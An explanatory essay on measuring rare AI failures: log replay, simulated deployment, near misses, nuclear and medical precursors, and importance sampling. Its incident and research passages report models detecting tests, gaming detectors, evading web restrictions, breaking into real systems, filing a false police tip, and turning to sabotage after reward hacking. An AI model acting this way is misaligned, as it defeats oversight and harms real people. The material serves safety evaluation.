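Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge. A model trained on their recordings then generated short videos, and contractors spent another ten hours drawing curves to show how good or bad each moment was. The resulting agent collected two of three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary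 reinforcement learning, and the contractors' own mistakes caused most of them.

In one variant that involved no catastrophes, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the environment model, and collected new ratings. The agent was about as safe as before. The model's training data contained no falls, but the raters knew what an edge was and gave low scores to moments close to it. This worked because the raters could see the danger before a fall, whereas a video of an agent about to delete the only copy of a file might look ordinary.

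### Rerunning logged situations with a new model

Developers of language models now use a related method in which they take a real recorded conversation, delete the old model's reply, and have a new model write one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's use of this method on about 1.3 million conversations. Automated graders measured how often 20 types of bad behavior appeared in the new replies, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release.

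Rerunning the new model on logged situations removes part of the positivity problem, because the new model may take actions there that the old model never took. If the new server agent purges 1% of files, rerunning 10,000 logged decisions should produce about 100 purges. This is useful for language models because we can't simply read their probabilities of whole courses of action from a rule.

The target policy would overwrite about 5,000 of the 10,000 files, but the old agent overwrote only about 100 of those, so the log does not contain the consequences of overwriting the other 4,900. A judge has to work out what would have happened. Replay can make a rare-outcome problem easier, because overwrites are common even though losses are rare, but only if the judge knows why overwriting is dangerous.

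According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, but it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

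Williams and colleagues usually regenerate only one reply. In early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve their forecasts. A single reply may be enough for ordinary misbehavior, but it cannot show harm that requires several actions, such as overwriting a file and then its backup.

The consequences of actions are harder to ignore with agents, because an agent's next action depends on what its last one did. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools, to avoid risking damage to live systems. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair. It chose the simulated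 one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean that the third model could not tell the difference.

A simulated response can be convincing but wrong. If past deletions in the database all returned a success message, the simulator will probably return one for a purge too, even if the purge would have destroyed the last copy. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and new dangers are most likely to appear on those paths.

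OpenAI states that in its experiments the method also could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding rarer failures requires deliberately sampling for them.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use, so Williams and colleagues also measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognizes different tests.

| Source of the records | Model calls it a test when asked | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Model reasons about oversight |
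|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Rerun conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model often relied on simple clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Rerun conversations come from real users, so they lack most of these clues. The last two columns count only what the model wrote, so they could miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

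Realistic situations in which an AI could cause a catastrophe are hard to obtain. Ordinary logged situations look real, but few of them offer a chance to do something terrible. An adversary can invent many that do, but these are more likely to look artificial.

Adversarial training is especially weak when the agent can recognize imagined cases. Suppose the agent receives a penalty whenever it deletes the only copy of some data in an imagined case. It could learn never to do that, or to avoid it only when the case looks imagined. Both policies get the same score on every test the agent recognizes, so no number of those tests can show which one it has learned.

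### When to trust the judge or the simulator

In all these methods, the knowledge that an action is dangerous comes from outside the clean log. The engineers knew the rule about second copies, the simulated user had access to the trap's location, and the contractors knew about edges. The methods apply this knowledge to more cases and are as reliable as the source of the knowledge.

Developers can test a simulator by running the old model in it and comparing the results with the model's real record. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and found that differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of their largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The check only works for behavior common enough to appear in the real record. If the old model never purged a file, the check can't distinguish a simulator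 in which purging is harmless from one in which it is fatal.

A simulator is more trustworthy when it contains the mechanism that causes the damage. A purge command run on a full copy of the servers acts on a real file system, so its effect can be observed directly. A language model that imitates the servers can only predict what the command would print. Even the full copy will give misleading results if it includes backups that the live servers lack.

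A judge can be tested with planted transcripts that are known to end in disaster. These could include reconstructions of accidents at other companies, such as the deletion of the television show. If the judge flags all of 300 such transcripts, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on the share it misses. The bound covers only the kinds of disaster that somebody thought of planting. Still, a judge can recognize a disaster without having anticipated it, and a search may find a sequence of commands that no administrator would have imagined but any would call dangerous.

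Catastrophic plans become harder to recognize as agents become more capable. A judge who does not understand a plan may think it harmless. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behavior rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which future models may leave incomplete or learn to disguise. The judge may then need help from another AI system, and developers would have to show that this system can recognize catastrophes that it has never seen.

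## Proxies and near misses

An agent that has never destroyed a file may still have come close, and close calls are often common enough to count. A near miss is a recorded event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Near misses are one kind of proxy. A proxy is an observable event, more common than the catastrophe, that people use in its place. A small catastrophe is neither a near miss nor a proxy, because the feared kind of harm has happened on a smaller scale.

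| Event | Server example |
|---|---|
| Proxy | The agent overwrites more files per day than usual |
| Near miss | The agent overwrites a file that missed last night's backup, but an older copy survives |
| Small catastrophe | The agent destroys one customer's only file, when the company's main fear is losing the whole database |

An analyst can conclude from a small catastrophe that all the safeguards can fail at once, but from a near miss only that some failed and at least one held.

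### The factor that near misses leave out

Near misses are harmless by definition, so the calculation needs a word for the dangerous event before anyone knows how it will end. Engineers call it a precursor. If every catastrophe begins with a precursor, then

P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) × P(catastrophe | precursor)

Suppose one in 50 files on the company's servers misses the nightly backup, and one in 20 of those has no older copy either. One file in 1,000 is then a sole copy, as before. The target policy overwrites half of all files, so it causes a precursor in 0.5 × 0.02 = 1% of decisions and destroys a file in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of them.

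The old log is fairly informative about the first factor. Its 200 overwrites should include about four precursors, each with a weight of 25, so the estimated precursor rate under the target policy is 4 × 25/10,000 = 1%. This estimate has a typical error of 50%, compared with 224% for an estimate based on destroyed files. But all four precursors ended harmlessly, which would be unsurprising for a wide range of values of the second factor.

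| Chance that a precursor destroys a file | Chance that all four end harmlessly | Target policy's risk per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5% (the true value) | 81% | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.005 |

Collecting more near misses doesn't solve this. If a log of n decisions contains k near misses of weight w, the estimate of the first factor is wk/n. When k is large enough for the rule of three, the upper bound on the second factor is 3/k. Their product is 3w/n, which doesn't depend on k. The company could have calculated the same bound from the clean log without counting near misses.

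The second factor has to come from somewhere else. Here the company can estimate it safely by taking 1,000 files that missed a backup and checking how many have an older copy.

The calculation omits catastrophes that have no precursor. Suppose that only one in 40 of the files that missed a backup lacks an older copy, but that one file in 2,000 has a "backup" that is just a link to the original. Overwriting still destroys one file in 1,000. A company that knew both factors exactly would estimate the target policy's risk at 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025, half the true figure, because overwriting a linked file never looks like a close call.

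### Precursors in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated the second factor for reactors since 1979. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and inspectors stationed at each plant would notice a missing report, according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. Analysts screen the reports and run the worrying ones through a model of the plant. An event generally counts as a precursor if it created at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 165 event reports yielded 24 cases for analysis and nine precursors, and an inspection yielded a tenth precursor.

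The calculation uses an event tree, which starts from what went wrong, such as the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage. In the first study, they calculated the probability that a safeguard would fail by dividing its recorded failures by the estimated number of times that plants had used or tested it. They also allowed for operators fixing the problem in time.

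The server company could do the same. If one file in five lacks a weekly copy and one in four lacks a monthly copy, multiplying the two fractions gives the one file in 20 that has no older copy. The company can learn both fractions from harmless failures. But this calculation assumes that the two kinds of backup fail independently. If a full disk had stopped the monthly backup of every file that lacked a weekly copy, one file in five would have no older copy.

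One precursor closely resembled a later accident. On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the water in a steam generator. A relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage from this event at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. That reactor had already had a different precursor in April 1978, rated at 6 in 1,000.

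The NRC made these ratings in hindsight, since it set up the program after the Three Mile Island accident and published its first major report in 1982. The sum of the ratings is the expected number of core-damage accidents. The NRC lists 36 events before the accident with a rating of at least 1 in 1,000, and these add up to 0.95. The 21 later events add up to 0.11. US commercial plants had one core-damage accident in the first period and have had none since. The ratings agree well with this record, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, and the analysts already knew about the accident.

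Estimates of the accident rate had a more mixed record. Sattison reports that the precursors of 1969–1979 implied 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and those of 1980–1981 only 0.16. US plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the first rate, they would have had at least nine more severe accidents, compared with fewer than one at the second. Changes that regulators ordered after Three Mile Island may explain much of the gap, but the NRC also thinks its early, simplified calculations may have exaggerated the risk of some events.

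A simple count of precursors would have been much less useful than the ratings, because a few events account for most of the risk. Two events, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, make up almost three-quarters of the total risk before Three Mile Island. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of that decade's total.

The ratings also depend on what the models include. Most of the NRC's plant models omit fires and floods inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire has the highest rating on the list, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. In 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or lacked enough information.

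### Near-crashes on the road

Driving researchers can observe the second factor directly because minor crashes are common. The 100-Car study recorded 2 million miles of ordinary driving. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* extracts 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from it. A near-crash is one the driver avoided with a quick maneuver. About 8% of these dangerous encounters ended in a crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes from a larger US study called SHRP 2, which makes the figure there 39%.

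Much of this difference may come from definitions. SHRP 2 counted any contact with an object, or any tire leaving the road, as a crash. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* points out that researchers use different thresholds for braking, swerving and following distance to identify near-crashes, so the same recordings can yield different counts. An analyst who applied the 8% from one study to near-crashes from another could be wrong by a factor of five.

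Even this advantage disappears for the worst outcomes. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the expected number of deaths in the 100-Car study was about 0.03. Researchers use near-crashes partly because they assume a positive correlation with crashes, as *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety* notes. The 100-Car data cannot show whether that correlation extends from minor collisions to deaths.

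### A drug that improved the proxy and killed patients

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy that a trial measures instead of the outcome that matters to patients. Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of the treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of the effect on the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

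P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome. For the server company, this means that a decision with a precursor must be equally likely to destroy a file under the old and new policies, and so must a decision without one. To check this from outcomes, the company would need to have observed destroyed files under both policies.

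The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed what can happen when the condition fails. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The CAST investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed these beats, then randomly assigned those for whom it did to the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average follow-up of ten months.

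| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths from arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 (8.3%) | 43 |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 (3.5%) | 16 |

Irregular heartbeats predicted death in patients who were not taking the drugs. The drugs reduced the irregular beats but raised the risk of death, so in patients who took them, fewer irregular beats no longer indicated a lower risk.

The mistake was visible in CAST because deaths were common. If deaths had been a thousand times rarer in both groups, the trial would have had a 91% chance of recording none, and the drugs would then have looked successful. A proxy can also mislead when no drug affects it. In the stroke study, for example, the reward partly reflected how ill patients were on arrival.

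### Training against a proxy

Training an agent to avoid precursors can fail in the same way as the CAST drugs. Suppose the server company penalizes every precursor it detects, and the detected rate falls from 1% of decisions to 0.1%. The agent may have learned to check for a backup before overwriting a file, in which case the risk has fallen tenfold. Or it may have learned to falsely mark files as backed up before overwriting them. The training score is the same in both cases, as it is with an agent that recognizes tests. In the second case, the detector misses nine precursors in ten, so the company estimates the risk as 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 when it is still 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

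Choosing among finished agents can cause a similar problem without any tampering. If the company tests many agents and deploys the one with the fewest precursors, it removes failures that give a warning but keeps those that don't, such as overwriting linked files. Keeping one proxy out of both training and selection helps, because the agent has had no chance to learn to satisfy it. That proxy still has to predict the catastrophe, however.

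### Learned danger signals

Researchers can train a model to recognize a danger signal instead of choosing one by hand. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a problem with agents that learn by trial and error. As an agent improves, it has fewer accidents, so its recent experience contains few examples of them. The neural network gradually loses what it learned about avoiding the situations that lead to accidents, and the accidents return.

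Their solution is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the chance F(s) of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps from situation s. In ordinary training, the target value for an action is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. Lipton and colleagues subtract a penalty:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fear model learns from situations that came shortly before the agent's own catastrophes, so the agent receives a warning before another one occurs.

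In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues used hospital records to try to identify treatments to avoid, which can be easier than finding the best one. A dead-end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability at least λ, their rule lets a policy choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. One network learns from deaths and another from recoveries, and the method flags a likely dead-end when both indicate one. In records of sepsis patients, Fatemi and colleagues found evidence of dead-ends, and they also found differences between the treatments doctors gave and those the rule would allow.

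Both methods can warn well before the harm, but they learn from observed bad outcomes, so neither could learn a danger signal from the clean server log. The company could instead train a model to predict the four precursors, but that model could not estimate how often they lead to a destroyed file.

### A false tip and an 81-day delay

AI developers have begun to publish their own records of close calls. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running a test in which it made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide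 Tip* (2026).

The message was marked as spam in the website's tip records and never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police criticized the company for the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than several break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until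 it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behavior.

The false tip was a near miss for a misdirected murder investigation, because the model gave the tip and only the way it was handled prevented the harm. Using a link shortener is better described as a proxy, because it suggests that the model will work around a restriction to finish a task but was not about to lead to any particular disaster.

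The delay makes the first factor of the calculation harder to estimate, though near misses are supposed to make it easy. For 81 days, a count of known incidents would have left out the false tip. The earlier break-ins were also hard to find. In September 2026, Anthropic said that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

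Even a complete count needs a suitable denominator. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, about 21%. The UK AI Security Institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity. Neither figure is the rate at which the model would take such actions in ordinary use.

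### Does mild misbehavior predict severe misbehavior?

Before the break-ins, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behavior. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that this was a more severe form of a known problem, but its tests before release had not shown that it could be this severe. The earlier events at Davis-Besse had also revealed a kind of failure without showing how severe it could become.

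Comparisons between models give some support for using mild misbehavior as a proxy. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and it took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs in a simulated version of the incident. Two newer models did so in about 30%. But Anthropic built these simulations after the incident, and the comparison covers only a few models. In addition, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

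An experiment can test whether training a model in one kind of misbehavior causes the other. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though it hadn't been trained to do so. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models. But the researchers also found that the severe behavior largely disappeared when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, even though the model still cheated. The amount of cheating was therefore a poor guide to the danger without knowing how the model had been trained, which violates Prentice's condition.

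Developers can sometimes measure the second factor by rerunning a near miss. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack, so it was probably luck that the model stopped the first time. Reruns measure only the model's part of this factor. For the false murder tip, they could show how often Claude would submit the form, but not how often the police would act on it.

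## Estimating rare failures by sampling for them

Restarting an agent from a near miss puts it back into one dangerous situation, but an evaluator can also choose every situation in a test. A fixed log limits the server company to the cases and actions that the logging policy produced. In its own test, the company can make dangerous cases common and correct for the oversampling with importance weights. It can also judge the agent's commands without carrying them out, or run them on copied servers where a failure does no harm.

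The evaluator draws test cases from a proposal distribution that makes rare failures more common. One file in 1,000 on the company's servers is a sole copy, and the target policy overwrites half of all files. With ordinary testing, the company needs about 200,000 decisions to estimate the risk with a typical error of 10%. Suppose it instead uses its inventory to test the agent only on sole copies. Each test then has a weight of 0.001, because sole copies are 1,000 times as common in the test as on the servers. In 100 tests the agent overwrites about 50 files, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/100 = 0.0005. These 100 tests also give a typical error of 10%.

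Clean tests also become more informative. If a safer version of the agent handles 3,000 sole copies without destroying one, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.001 per sole copy, or one in a million per decision. Ordinary testing would need three million clean decisions to reach the same bound. The company can leave out the other files only because it knows that overwriting them is harmless.

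### The ideal proposal

Let p(x) be the probability of a case or output x in real use, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability P is the sum of p(x)h(x). An evaluator who samples from a proposal q averages the terms h(x)p(x)/q(x), which gives P on average, as with a log, provided that q can produce every failure. The variance of one term is

Σ p(x)²h(x)/q(x) − P²

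This variance is zero if

q(x) = p(x)h(x)/P

The ideal proposal therefore produces only failures, in their true proportions. Every sample then has weight P, so a single sample gives the exact answer.

Evaluators can't sample from this distribution directly, because the formula contains the unknown P and they would have to know in advance which cases are failures. Running the agent normally and keeping only the failures would produce the right distribution, but this is the brute-force testing they want to avoid. In practice, they look for a proposal distribution that is close to the ideal and easy to sample from.

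The formula changes if the evaluator controls how a test starts but not what the agent then does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best proposal is then proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability that case x leads to failure. If one case always fails and an equally common one fails 1% of the time, the evaluator should test the first case ten times as often as the second. Testing it a hundred times as often would leave so few tests of the second case that each of its failures would carry a very large weight.

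### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones, so it doesn't need a proposal distribution. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris for the method.

Suppose a customer database has six copies. At each stage of a simulation, the agent has a one in ten chance of deleting another copy, so it destroys the whole database once in a million runs. The company proceeds as follows:

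1. Start 1,000 runs. About 100 of them delete a copy, and the company saves the state of the simulation at that moment.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states. About 100 of these delete a second copy.
3. Repeat until some runs have deleted the sixth copy, then multiply the six fractions.

The estimate is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a million. If the stages are independent, these 6,000 partial runs give a typical error of about 23%. Direct testing would need about 18 million runs to be as accurate, and 6,000 direct runs would almost certainly contain no loss.

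*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that each checkpoint must contain everything the simulator needs to restart. The evaluator also needs a measure of progress towards the failure. Counting deleted copies works if the agent deletes them one at a time. But suppose the agent also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping the storage system holding all six copies at the start of each run. The true risk is then 11 in a million. There is a 99% chance that none of the first 1,000 runs will take this route, in which case the company will still get an estimate of about one in a million.

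### Finding the failures of learned agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts, which gave too few falls to train a model to predict them. The researchers instead trained a network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training. They used the network to predict which starting conditions would cause a failure, and concentrated the tests on those conditions.

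| Tests needed for a typical agent | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the risk within a factor of three, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the risk within a factor of three, guided by the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the effort needed to find a failure in the humanoid agent by a factor of about 3,100, but it reduced the effort needed to estimate the risk by a factor of only 34. The second gain was smaller because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure. Repeating the cases that had caused failures in training was less reliable than using the predictor, since one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those cases and still failed on others.

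Guided tests also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

This approach assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to those of the final one. It also requires the weaker agents to fail, which is harmless in a simulator. The server company would have to let crude early versions of the agent destroy files on copied servers and learn from those losses.

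Uesato and colleagues controlled only the start of each test. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that also influences what happens during the test, for example through the behavior of other vehicles. The method treats the environment as an opponent that learns to cause failures, and importance weights correct the estimate for the opponent's interference. In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, the method reached the correct estimate after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. The weights work as they do for logged data, with the environment's normal behavior as the target policy and the opponent's behavior as the logging policy. The method requires a simulator in which the evaluator can adjust events this way.

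### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem with more extreme probabilities. They fed random strings of tokens to very small language models and estimated how often a model would give a particular token the highest probability of coming next. The true frequencies were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured these with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

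One group of methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. The other group, called activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to it, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the token. The best version of activation extrapolation split each recorded activity pattern into two parts and recombined the parts across patterns, turning 65,536 real patterns into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

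Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate overall. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a failure, and if it doesn't, the estimate will probably be zero. Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without finding one, but it has to assume that the two parts of each pattern are independent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test again and found that importance sampling often did return zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They proposed a third method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered.

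Which method came out best depended on the cost of an underestimate. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, splitting won on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates cost much more, the recombination method won because its errors were mostly on the high side. Wu and Hilton had used a scoring rule of this second kind, which penalizes an estimate q of a true probability p by

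p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This rule gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 to one ten times too high, and an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Their own rule gives zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user set how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates.

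Deciding whether to deploy an agent is a high-stakes decision, so a method that overestimates the chance of failure may be preferable to a more accurate one. Parulekar and Liu warn against treating any of these estimates as a guarantee of safety. Their method can produce patterns of internal activity that no real text would cause, and all the tests used models with at most four layers.

### A less safe model as the proposal

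Larger models write long replies and generate their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

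Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request by importance sampling, with a less safe variant of the model as the proposal. The variant writes the replies, another model judges whether they are harmful, and the importance weights correct for how much more likely the variant was than the original to write them. The weights are usable only if the variant stays close to the original, so the researchers try several variants on a sample of the requests and keep the one that best approximates the ideal proposal.

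The method's estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often a model responds to harmless requests with flattery or invented facts.

However, the brute-force figures are a weak check on the lowest estimates. They came from 10,000 replies per request, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also left out requests where brute force found no harmful replies, so it cannot show how accurate the method is for much rarer outputs, even though some published estimates are below one in a billion.

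### Giving promising beginnings more samples

Liu and colleagues, whose toxic-story experiment showed how often a badly allocated sample returns zero, do not use a second model. They start many replies with the original model and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones. They then copy replies in the small groups and drop some in the large ones, so that every group gets about the same number of continuations. The copies share their group's original weight.

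Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look unusual, with a combined weight of 0.01. The method replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and continues all of them. If 50 of the copies end in failure, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. The estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, but a poor grouping wastes samples. Early in a reply there is little text to judge, so Liu and colleagues group replies by the model's internal activity at first and by the judge's score later.

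The table compares the methods on the story prompt from that experiment, with the same number of samples per run. Rates are in toxic stories per 100,000, and the true rate was about 1.24. The row for ordinary sampling is calculated from the true rate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
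| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, grouping by judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Liu and colleagues, grouping by internal activity first | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

The last method almost never returns zero, and its estimates vary the least. But their standard deviation is still larger than the true value, so a single run could easily be several times too low. The method reduces variance only about as much as doubling the number of ordinary samples would. Angell and colleagues' method has a higher variance than ordinary sampling here, although variance makes a method that usually returns zero look better than it is.

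Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. In three categories of request, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 31% to 129%. Each average covers only five runs, and Liu and colleagues were testing their own method against a competitor, but the results suggest that the savings Angell and colleagues report depend on the model and the requests.

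### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Even an exact probability of failure for each test request doesn't cover the requests that nobody tested. A company may test 1,000 requests and then receive millions, and the most dangerous one will probably be one it did not test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous that request will be.

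The method starts with the elicitation probability of each request, which is the chance that the request produces a given bad output. If that output is a specific text, an evaluator can calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities without the model ever writing the text. The server company could do this for a purge command. Extreme value theory couldn't be applied to the losses in the company's log because they were all zero, but every request in the log has some positive probability of producing that command.

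Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If pₙ is the level that one request in n exceeds, the line implies the scaling law

−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k)

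where C and k come from the fit. Suppose −ln pₙ is 10 for one request in 100 and 8 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies it by 0.8.

| Number of requests | −ln pₙ | Forecast for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 0.006 |

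The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the factor were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the last figure would be 0.02.

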